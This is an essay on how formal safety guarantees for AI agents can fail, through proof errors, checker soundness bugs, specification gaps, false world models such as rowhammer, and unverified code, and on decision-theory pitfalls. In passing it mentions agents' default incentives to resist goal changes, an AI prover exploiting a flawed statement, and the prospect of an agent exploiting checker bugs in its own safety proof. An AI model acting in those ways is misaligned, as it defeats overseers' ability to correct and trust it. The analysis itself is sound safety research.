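# What to do if formal proofs about an AI's goals or decision theory turn out to be wrong: backup plans and their limits

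## What a proof about an AI's goals or decisions would establish

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, usually a computer program or a chip, meets a precisely stated requirement. Since at least 2005, some researchers worried about very capable artificial intelligence have hoped to apply this method to the goals of an AI agent (any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) and to how it makes decisions. They were thinking of agents that might outthink their makers and rewrite their own programs, so that nobody could count on catching mistakes one at a time.

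A proof about an AI's goals or decisions can contain an error, prove the wrong thing, or rest on false assumptions about the world. A fallback is anything meant to keep the outcome acceptable if the proof fails in one of these ways, such as a working off switch or an agent that accepts correction. How much fallback a project needs depends on what its proof would establish if it were correct, which is often less than the word "proof" suggests.

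### A thermostat with a proof

Suppose a thermostat reads the room temperature once a minute. If the reading is below 20 °C, it runs the heater for the next minute; otherwise it leaves the heater off. The owner wants a comfortable room, and an engineer turns that wish into a *specification*, a formal statement of what a system must do or avoid: if the temperature starts between 19 and 21 °C, it is in that range at every later reading.

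To prove this, the engineer needs a *world model*, a formal description of the environment, because the thermostat's program doesn't specify how the heater affects the room. Suppose the sensor is exact and the room's temperature changes by at most one degree a minute, never falling while the heater is on and never rising while it is off. If the temperature is at least 19 but below 20, the heater runs, and the next reading is between 19 and 21. If the temperature is between 20 and 21, the heater stays off, and the next reading is again between 19 and 21. So if the room is in the range at one reading, it is in the range at the next, and therefore at all later ones.

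A formal *proof* is a list of steps like these, each of which follows by a fixed rule from earlier steps or from the axioms, the assumptions at the start. Because the rules are mechanical, a program called a *proof checker* can confirm every step. It would catch a mistake in the engineer's second case, but it would miss problems with the world model or the specification. For example, an open window in January could let the room cool while the heater runs, which would make the world model false. A faulty heater could also fill the room with carbon monoxide at a steady 20 °C, and nothing in the specification rules that out. We therefore need to judge the whole *guarantee*, meaning the proof together with the specification, the world model and whatever else it depends on.

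One of those other dependencies is easy to forget. The program in the proof has to match the program that runs. For example, Amazon's cloud business AWS uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker, to prove security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for access permissions. AWS then tests the production code against that model. The proof covers only the model, so the evidence that the production code matches it comes only from testing.

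The thermostat follows a fixed rule. The agents that researchers wanted to prove things about would instead choose actions using their beliefs and a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome. Such an agent tries to make the expected value of that number as high as possible. Suppose a cleverer thermostat assigns 10 to a warm room with the heater off, 8 to a warm room with the heater on (fuel costs money) and 0 to a cold room. It puts the chance of a cold room at 70% if it leaves the heater off and at zero if it turns the heater on. Leaving the heater off has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and turning it on has an expected utility of 8, so the thermostat turns it on. "Take the action with the highest expected utility" is a simple *decision theory*, a rule for determining which available action is best, given beliefs and a utility function.

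That rule is incomplete. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that someone still has to define which actions are "available" and what "would happen" under each. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so when it assesses any other action, it is assessing something that never happens. These definitions don't matter for a heater, but they start to matter when other parties predict the agent and act on their predictions.

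### Three claims one might prove

People who talk of proving an AI safe may have quite different theorems in mind.

One is goal preservation. If the clever thermostat can rewrite its own program, its designers might prove that every *successor*, meaning any later agent that it builds or turns itself into, has the same utility function. This is a claim about programs, and it holds whether the utility function is good or bad. If the original utility function leaves out carbon monoxide, every successor's will too.

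Another is correct choice, which means that the agent always takes the action its decision theory ranks highest given its beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. If the true chance of a cold room in the example is 10%, leaving the heater off is worth 9 and heating is a mistake, but the thermostat that heats because it estimates a 70% chance still satisfies the theorem.

Most people would want a proof that an AI will behave safely, which is a claim about what happens in the world and can't be stated without a world model. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto for this approach, relies on two propositions. The first is that engineers can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define formal "guardrails" for an AI. The second is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The second is true, and it makes proof attractive. But the impossibility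 holds in the model, so the approach depends almost entirely on the first proposition, which is a lot to assume, especially for social systems.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to create an oscillator circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would have had no radio, so a proof about it would not have covered how the real circuit worked.

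The original hope was more modest than proving that an AI would behave safely. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that published Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. For the October 2013 MIRI post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, looked into what Yudkowsky had meant by "provable". He thought Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in the AI, rather than proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. Such proofs correspond to goal preservation and correct choice, and even complete success with both would not show that the goal was good.

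### Why self-modifying agents seemed to need proofs

Yudkowsky gave the central argument in a mailing-list comment of September 2005. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but that a machine can verify the proof if people choose the intermediate results. Such a proof doesn't give certainty, since its axioms might be inconsistent. It matters because, if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, since there are "no independent sources of failure".

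If 10,000 judgements are each 99.99% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. With 100,000 judgements, it is about 0.005%.

An agent that keeps rewriting itself is like someone making such judgements, and any one mistake could corrupt the goal that all its successors inherit. Yudkowsky made this point in January 2013, in the discussion under *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (SI was the Singularity Institute, MIRI's earlier name). He said that over a billion modifications, any independent chance of the goal system warping adds up to about 1. Strictly, this requires the chance per modification to be well above one in a billion. To keep the total risk at 1%, the risk per rewrite could be only about one in a hundred billion, and a tester would need roughly 300 billion trials without a failure to support that figure.

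A proof keeps the risk of error from multiplying but doesn't remove it. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, the conclusion of a correctly checked proof carries that 1% risk however long the proof is. A thousand rewrites approved on the same axioms also carry that 1% risk in total, not 1% each. But if the axioms are false, all the rewrites can go wrong together.

Consistency is also too weak a condition for what Yudkowsky wanted. The axiom "the room never cools while the heater is on" is consistent, but it is false whenever someone opens a window. When he announced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), his draft paper with Herreshoff about agents that approve the construction of successors with similar goals, he used the stronger condition that the axioms be true of what they describe. He thought this was realistic for the early stages of self-modification because they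 take place inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment. That is reasonable for chips, but it gives no reason to expect true axioms about people or economies.

Methods other than proof can also avoid independent failures. A supermartingale is a random process that never drifts upward on average. If some non-negative measure of an agent's error were a supermartingale, the chance that it would ever reach a hundred times its starting value would be at most 1%, however many steps the agent took. The 2005 argument supports any method that avoids independent failures, and formal proof is the best understood of these.

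Soares and Fallenstein also argue that a parent agent can't check a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation, because if the parent could do that, the successor would not be smarter. The parent has to establish something general about the successor without predicting its individual actions, and theorems are well suited to that.

Theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that a consistent formal system of any reasonable strength can't prove its own soundness. The parent therefore can't prove that its successor's reasoning is sound by arguing that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this "Löbian obstacle" for agents that reason by pure logic, and a very crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities, but they left the general problem for probabilistic agents open. Yudkowsky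 acknowledged that the agents in the paper are very far from how a realistic AI would work, but argued that someone who can't solve the simplified problem has no hope of solving the real one.

### Two doubts about any such proof

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, wrote in an online comment that he feared researchers in this programme would show a design to be safe, and then either the proof or its formal definition of safety would turn out to be wrong. Cryptographers still make both mistakes after decades of proving systems secure. Dai expected proofs about an AI's goals to be harder, probably by a large margin, and expected that researchers would not have decades to refine the technique.

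Someone asked Dai why cryptography was the right comparison, given that proofs about ordinary algorithms seem to fail less often. He guessed that programmers can test an algorithm, and so weed out false claims before anyone tries to prove them, and that a correct algorithm is easier to define than a secure system. Both problems look worse for an AI's goals than for cryptography. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent agent has the right goal by releasing it, and we are further from defining the right goal than from defining security.

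Muehlhauser made the same two points in his 2013 post: people can never be completely certain that a specification captures everything they care about, or that a complex proof is free of error. He considered specification harder for AI than for security or ordinary software safety, because specifying what makes an AI's goals good requires a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. He still wanted the proofs because they would give more confidence than one could otherwise have. He doesn't list false world models separately, and he puts the cryptographic version, in which attackers recover secrets from a device's power consumption, under incomplete specification. False world models are worth treating separately because engineers fix them by finding out more about the world, rather than by thinking harder about what people want.

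*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* argues that a proof of friendliness (then the term for having goals that are good for humanity) may be wrong, and that any real implementation will involve compromises that the theory leaves out. It concludes that even a theoretically friendly design would need the protections a sensible team would put around an unproven one.

MIRI's agenda of 2014 has room for this conclusion, since Soares and Fallenstein split the problem into three parts:

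- **Reliable design** is about building an agent that dependably pursues whatever goals it has, including in situations its programmers never imagined. Decision theory, realistic world models and reasoning about smarter successors all belong here, and so do goal preservation and correct choice.
- **Error tolerance** is about agents that stay open to repair. Soares and Fallenstein take mistakes in early systems to be inevitable, and expect most agents by default to have incentives to resist changes to their goals. They want agents that are *corrigible*, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down and do not work against them.
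- **Value specification** is about the content of the goal. An agent told to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects, because "without doing anything bad" was never part of its instructions. Soares and Fallenstein think it implausible that anyone could write out such intentions in full, and so look for ways in which an agent could learn them.

Reliability alone doesn't help if the goal is wrong, because a reliable agent will reliably pursue the wrong goal. Error tolerance is meant to help when either the goal is wrong or reliability fails, but in 2014 it was also an open research problem. Corrigibility had no satisfactory formal definition, which any proof about it would need.

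### The position in late 2026

No leading AI system carries a proof of goal preservation, correct choice or safe behaviour. Developers train these systems with an automatic process that adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the outputs score well. Nobody writes down a utility function or a decision theory along the way, so it isn't obvious what a theorem would be about. In the 2013 discussion of the tiling paper, a critic objected that its formal model was one of perhaps ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, and would almost certainly not apply to whatever people ended up building. Yudkowsky answered that any formal starting point is progress, because it lets researchers state exactly what it can't do. So far, the critic has been right about the systems that companies went on to build. *Provably safe systems* proposes that researchers work out what a trained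 network has learned and convert it into a formal representation that they can reason about.

Proofs have become far easier to produce and check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI model Claude. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported the same day that all 175,187 modules compiled without error, that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Claude Code, an AI tool, ran those checks for him.

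*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day later (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics). Two of the checkers they used have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Where people can use these tools, they almost eliminate one of Muehlhauser's two doubts, the one about errors in long proofs.

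The communities dealt with the other doubt differently. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers then put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. This was feasible because the statement is only a few lines long and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than 150 years. Nobody has a comparable statement of what an AI's goals should be.

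## Checking where a guarantee can fail

Anyone relying on a guarantee can check five things in order: the proof itself, the proof checker and its axioms, the specification, the world model, and the parts of the system that the proof doesn't cover. No advanced AI agent has such a guarantee yet, so the evidence about what goes wrong at each step, and how people find out, comes from cryptography, mathematics, software and hardware.

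*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework that can guide an audit of a guarantee. It has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which supplies evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. That evidence may be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. A bad proof or a bad checker is a fault in the verifier. Parts of the system that the proof doesn't cover are, strictly speaking, gaps in the world model, which is supposed to include every effect relevant to the specification. But engineers find these gaps by different methods from other errors in the world model, so it helps to check for them separately.

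The framework also grades world models and specifications by how much assurance they give. The lowest grade for world models is having no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the AI's training data. The next is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands. Higher grades require a model that human experts have fully audited, and then one with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Specifications range from none at all to one that captures everything people might want. An auditor should ask for these grades early, because even a flawless proof based on an opaque simulator applies only to the simulator.

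### Errors in the proof

Security proofs in cryptography are usually reductions, which show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published such a proof for OMS, a new kind of digital signature that they claimed was more efficient and secure than similar systems. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that OMS was easy to break, as the 2013 MIRI post on provable security recounts. The four-page proof of Theorem 5.1 contained a mistake that nobody had noticed until the attack. The cipher mode OCB2, whose security proof was also wrong, went unbroken for fourteen years.

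In mathematics, wrong proofs are common but wrong results seem much rarer. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects cases of both. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results in the papers it covered were true, but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired a mathematician, Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years fixing them. She repaired every paper without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis.

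Gwern acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, and the estimates vary widely. Boas put the share of seriously flawed papers at half, while another mathematician put it at about 1%. The accounts are more consistent about the pattern of true results with bad proofs than about how common the flaws are.

It's unclear how much this should reassure us about AI. Gwern's tentative explanation is that mathematicians have good instincts about which statements are true and mostly try to prove those. Nobody has comparable experience with the goals of self-modifying agents. People who have built an agent will also want its safety theorem to be true, much as cryptographers want a scheme they hope to publish to be secure.

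Instincts can also be wrong for a long time. The Jacobian conjecture is about when polynomial maps have inverses. Mathematicians considered it a theorem after a supposed proof in 1939, and one of them later published three wrong proofs of it. The AI model Fable had helped show that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions by July 2026, when Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

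An auditor can find errors in a proof more reliably by translating it into a formal language than by rereading it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

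Most of the problems this exposed were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses. Another 34 departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages, were more serious. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found an issue in a published argument for it and took a different route, as they explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the theorem is true although its proof was wrong, so this case also fits Gwern's pattern.

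Leaving out a hypothesis is a minor error in a mathematics paper if everyone in the field knows to add it back. In a safety theorem it could be serious, because the theorem wouldn't apply wherever the missing condition failed. Experts can miss such gaps even in results they know well. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom's system flagged an assumption that Robert Aumann stated but never proved in a famous 1976 theorem. When the Harvard economist Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, called his colleagues about it, they told him that the assumption made sense and that Aumann surely knew it.

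Formalising a long proof used to take years of expert labour, which was a decent excuse for not doing it. Axiom formalised one in 24 days, so a developer who offers only a written argument for an AI's safety no longer has that excuse, and an auditor can reasonably demand that the argument be formalised.

### Errors in the checker and its axioms

Once a proof is formal, the auditor has to trust the program that checks it. In Lean, the critical part is the *kernel*, a fairly small program that must approve every step. A *soundness bug* is a mistake that lets the kernel accept an invalid proof. One such bug can be enough to prove any statement, because if the kernel accepts a contradiction, every statement follows from it.

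On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file three days later to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

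The bug was in how Lean's kernel handled data types defined in terms of themselves. To check some of these definitions, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the definition passed along a parameter that nothing in it used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression in that parameter and derive a contradiction from it. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but a program can send definitions straight to the kernel.

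The usual defence is to run a second, independently written checker. Kumar's file also passed the main checker of this kind, nanoda, in a version that was one week out of date. That version had the check that the kernel lacked, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression that the kernel skipped. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

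Two checkers are unlikely to fail on the same proof by accident, but using both offers less protection if something is searching for an invalid proof that passes both. Checkers can also share a bug. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its author had copied the design of the relevant part. This is an example of a *common cause*, a single fault that defeats several protections at once.

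Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, said in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that the kernel had missed. He compared using such a checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He recommends a smaller kernel instead. Lean's kernel has built-in support for complicated data types, whereas systems such as HOL Light start from a few simple principles and derive the rest outside the kernel, where mistakes can't lead to contradictions. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and several in the proof assistant Rocq came from complicated features in its kernel.

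De Moura's account contains some evidence on the other side. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for other bugs in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. People had gone looking for these bugs, so they aren't quite the cases Paulson was asking for. But they suggest that an up-to-date second checker stops most exploits, and running one takes few resources.

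The developers' longer-term answer was to prove things about the checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's own code, but not in the compiler that turns that code into a running program or in the *runtime*, the supporting code that handles jobs such as memory and large numbers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages. The guarantee still assumes that set theory is consistent, and it is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof.

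The worry about the runtime is practical. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof of a few lines with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The proof used a bug in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, which misbehaved when given an extremely large position. The kernel's logic was fine. Ilunga's team came across the bug while trying out an AI model for code review.

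Soundness bugs in Lean were rare for years before a spike in 2026, which Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes to AI models that had become very good at finding them. He hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone had asked it to. An auditor shouldn't assume this will last, especially if the agent that writes the proof is also its subject.

Axioms are easier to audit than kernels because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, accepted that someone might add an axiom for an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thought that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. This is a rule of thumb, and a proof about an AI could need many of them. Even the standard proofs in cryptography assume that the underlying mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved.

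### Gaps in the specification

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to build tools for AI-assisted verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Suppose a guarantee consists of a million-line proof, a one-page specification and a list of assumptions. Much of the doubt would be about the proof if people had written it by hand, but if AI agents write it and several good checkers accept it, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the specification and the assumptions. Better proof search doesn't reduce that doubt, so Ammann wants tools that help people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

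Cryptographers learned early that a correct proof can omit something important. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system is as hard as factoring a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who knows the primes can then recover *m*.

Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker can factor *n*, and so break the whole system, by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Take *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The user doesn't know which one the attacker picked. If the user answers 32, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 22 and finds the largest number that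 divides both 22 and 77, which is 11, a factor of *n*. If the user answers 45, the attacker finds 7 in the same way. The answers 10 and 67 reveal nothing. Each attempt therefore succeeds about half the time, so a few attempts are enough.

Rabin's theorem is correct, and the attack depends on it. Rabin had shown that anyone with a way to decrypt messages could use it to factor *n*, and the attacker gets the unwitting user to decrypt messages. The specification covered only attackers who had to work alone. Rivest found this gap by thinking about what else an attacker could do, and checking the proof again would not have revealed it. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher found a similar gap in an early version of the RSA system, where attackers could learn from the error messages that followed their failed attempts.

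Translating a requirement into a formal language creates further chances to get it wrong. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean could spot the mistake by reading the two lines, but Lean accepts the statement as well-formed and gives no warning until somebody tries to prove it and fails.

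The best recent counts come from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, and Xena Project counted 290 with usable Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a much smaller audit, in which a website used Xena Project's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

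These counts measure the gap between what people read and what the code proves, not how often AI-written specifications of software or of an agent's behaviour miss the intended meaning. That rate could well be worse, because mathematicians start from unusually precise definitions. Even in mathematics, checking can be laborious. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena Project reports having met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it.

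That evidence is good for a complete list of groups, because a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. It isn't good for safety specifications, because forgetting to rule out carbon monoxide, for example, makes the specification easier to satisfy and the proof easier to complete. A failed proof leads someone to investigate a specification that requires too much, but not one that requires too little.

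AI provers make this worse because they are good at finding easy proofs. The mathematical physicist John Baez reports that Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős by exploiting an error in the problem's formal statement. This can happen without any bad intent, because a system that searches for any proof will tend to find the shortest one, and a flawed statement often has a very short proof. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a reason to reread the specification.

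Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that no program can check in general whether a formal text means the same as the original. They show that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a task no program can do in every case. They also give examples of AI mistranslations, including one in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof doesn't match the written one.

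The impossibility result is only a limited problem for someone auditing a guarantee. If the formal specification is right, the formal proof doesn't have to follow the written argument. The result also concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't settle how well people and programs can do on a particular page. But no tool can certify the translation of every specification, so somebody has to read the translation.

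People checking a guarantee about an AI agent would have to read its definitions of terms like harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule against actions that may plausibly harm a human would require formal definitions of both harm and causation. Proposals for both exist, but neither is easy to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, which helps if the specifications have different gaps. If they all come from the same AI model or the same small team, they could easily share the same gaps. A specification can also describe exactly what its writers wanted and still permit bad decisions because the decision theory behind it is flawed.

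### False world models

The usual model of computer memory is a clear example of a false world model. Programmers assume that reading one location in memory leaves every other location unchanged, and nearly all proofs about programs rely on this. In an ordinary memory chip, each bit is stored as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second.

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim et al., 2014) showed that repeatedly activating a row of memory cells makes neighbouring rows lose their charge faster, so that some of their bits flip before the next refresh. This effect, now called rowhammer, appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested, from all three major manufacturers, and in some modules about 139,000 accesses were enough to cause it. The chips did not behave as their circuit diagram specified because engineers had packed the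 cells so close together that they interfered with one another.

The following year, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google turned rowhammer into working attacks. One attack defeated Native Client, a system for running untrusted programs safely. Native Client checked a program's instructions before running it and rejected any program that contained unsafe ones. Their program passed the check and then flipped bits in its own instructions until they became unsafe. A proof that the check worked would not have prevented the attack, because the program changed after the check.

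Kim and colleagues discovered the extent of Rowhammer by experimenting on real chips. Nobody could have found it by studying a proof or a specification. Finding errors in a world model generally requires comparing the model with the world, and the comparison has to be repeated as the world changes. Rowhammer got worse as manufacturers made memory cells smaller, so a model that was accurate for older chips became false for newer ones.

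Dalrymple and colleagues propose two partial remedies. One is to make the world model pessimistic, so that it allows everything that could really happen and some things that couldn't. A memory model in which neighbouring bits might flip would have covered rowhammer. The other is to prove the specification for a whole set of world models, even when nobody can say how probable each one is. The guarantee then holds if any model in the set is accurate. With both remedies, the more possibilities are allowed, the less one can prove. Both also work only if somebody thought to include the right possibility, and hardly anyone would have thought of neighbouring bits flipping before rowhammer was discovered.

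The AI may itself make the world model false. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, so that an earlier safety assessment may no longer be valid. They recommend assuming that a powerful AI will create situations that its designers never modelled. Ammann's programme plans to check, while a system is running, whether new observations fit the world model. Such a check can reveal that a guarantee no longer holds, but it may be too late to prevent harm.

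### Parts that the proof doesn't cover

Real systems nearly always combine verified and unverified parts. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs by reviewing and testing the code, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

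Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, attributes the problems to wrong assumptions in the verified code about the unverified parts.

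This study can be read as an embarrassment for verification, because all 16 bugs were in systems that had proofs. It can also be read as a success, because the proofs worked where they applied and the researchers used them to decide where else to look.

Tests of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, gave a similar result. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, translated each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. They found bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof didn't cover at the time, but after about six years of processor time they had found none in the verified parts that optimise the code.

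AI-written software already shows the same division. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation so that the tester, a Claude agent, wouldn't know the code was verified. Claude then ran the program on distorted inputs more than 105 million times over about 19 hours.

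A search for bugs in a partly verified Lean program found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that opens archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file labeled as containing several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, where a request for an enormous block of memory produced a tiny one, and the program then wrote past its end. This bug affected every version of Lean up to that point, and it affected more than one step of the audit because some proof checkers depend on the same runtime.

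An auditor should therefore list everything between the verified design and the running system, and focus most of the testing there. For an AI agent, the list would include the compiler, the chips, the code that passes its decisions to the outside world, and probably a trained network. Someone also has to confirm that the proof is about the system that is actually running. Ammann treats this as an open problem whenever one organisation has to rely on another's proof. It's even harder for an agent that rewrites itself, because the confirmation has to be repeated after every rewrite.

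## When the proof is valid and the agent still decides badly

Suppose an auditor finds nothing wrong with the proof, the checker, the chips or the code. As proved, the agent takes whatever action its decision theory ranks highest, and every successor inherits its utility function. The agent can still decide badly, because neither theorem shows that the ranking is good or that the utility function will keep making sense. The known cases are toy problems, but they matter to anyone judging a guarantee, partly because in several of them the agent would pass a reasonable set of tests.

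### Losing to an exact copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Say each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player cares only about its own money. Now suppose both players are copies of the same deterministic program, with the same inputs.

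*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks actions by what they would cause. Neither copy can physically affect the other's choice, so a CDT agent treats that choice as fixed. Defecting earns the agent $3 instead of $2 if the other copy cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if it defects. Defecting is a dollar better either way, so the agent defects, and this reasoning proves that its choice is correct by the standard of CDT. The other copy does the same, so they get $1 each, while two copies of a program that cooperated would have got $2 each.

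CDT goes wrong here by comparing outcomes that can't happen. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, the copies have no causal connection, but they logically must behave identically, so one can't cooperate while the other defects. A good decision theory would account for such constraints, but nobody knows how to formalise them in general. It isn't even clear what counts as a copy. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or make the same choice only 98% of the time.

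*Evidential decision theory* (EDT), CDT's traditional rival, handles the 98% case by treating the agent's own choice as evidence about the other player's. Cooperating is then worth 0.98 × $2 = $1.96, and defecting is worth 0.98 × $1 + 0.02 × $3 = $1.04. Cooperating is worth more whenever the two choices match more than 75% of the time. The usual objection is that a choice can be evidence of something without influencing it. If smoking were harmless but a genetic lesion caused both smoking and lung cancer, EDT would seem to advise people not to smoke, although abstaining would do nothing to prevent cancer.

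Testing would easily expose CDT's mistake, but only if somebody thought to pair the agent with itself or with a good predictor of its behaviour. Against unrelated opponents, the other player's choice is independent of the agent's, so a CDT agent earns as much as any agent could.

Programs that read each other's code can do better. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S.

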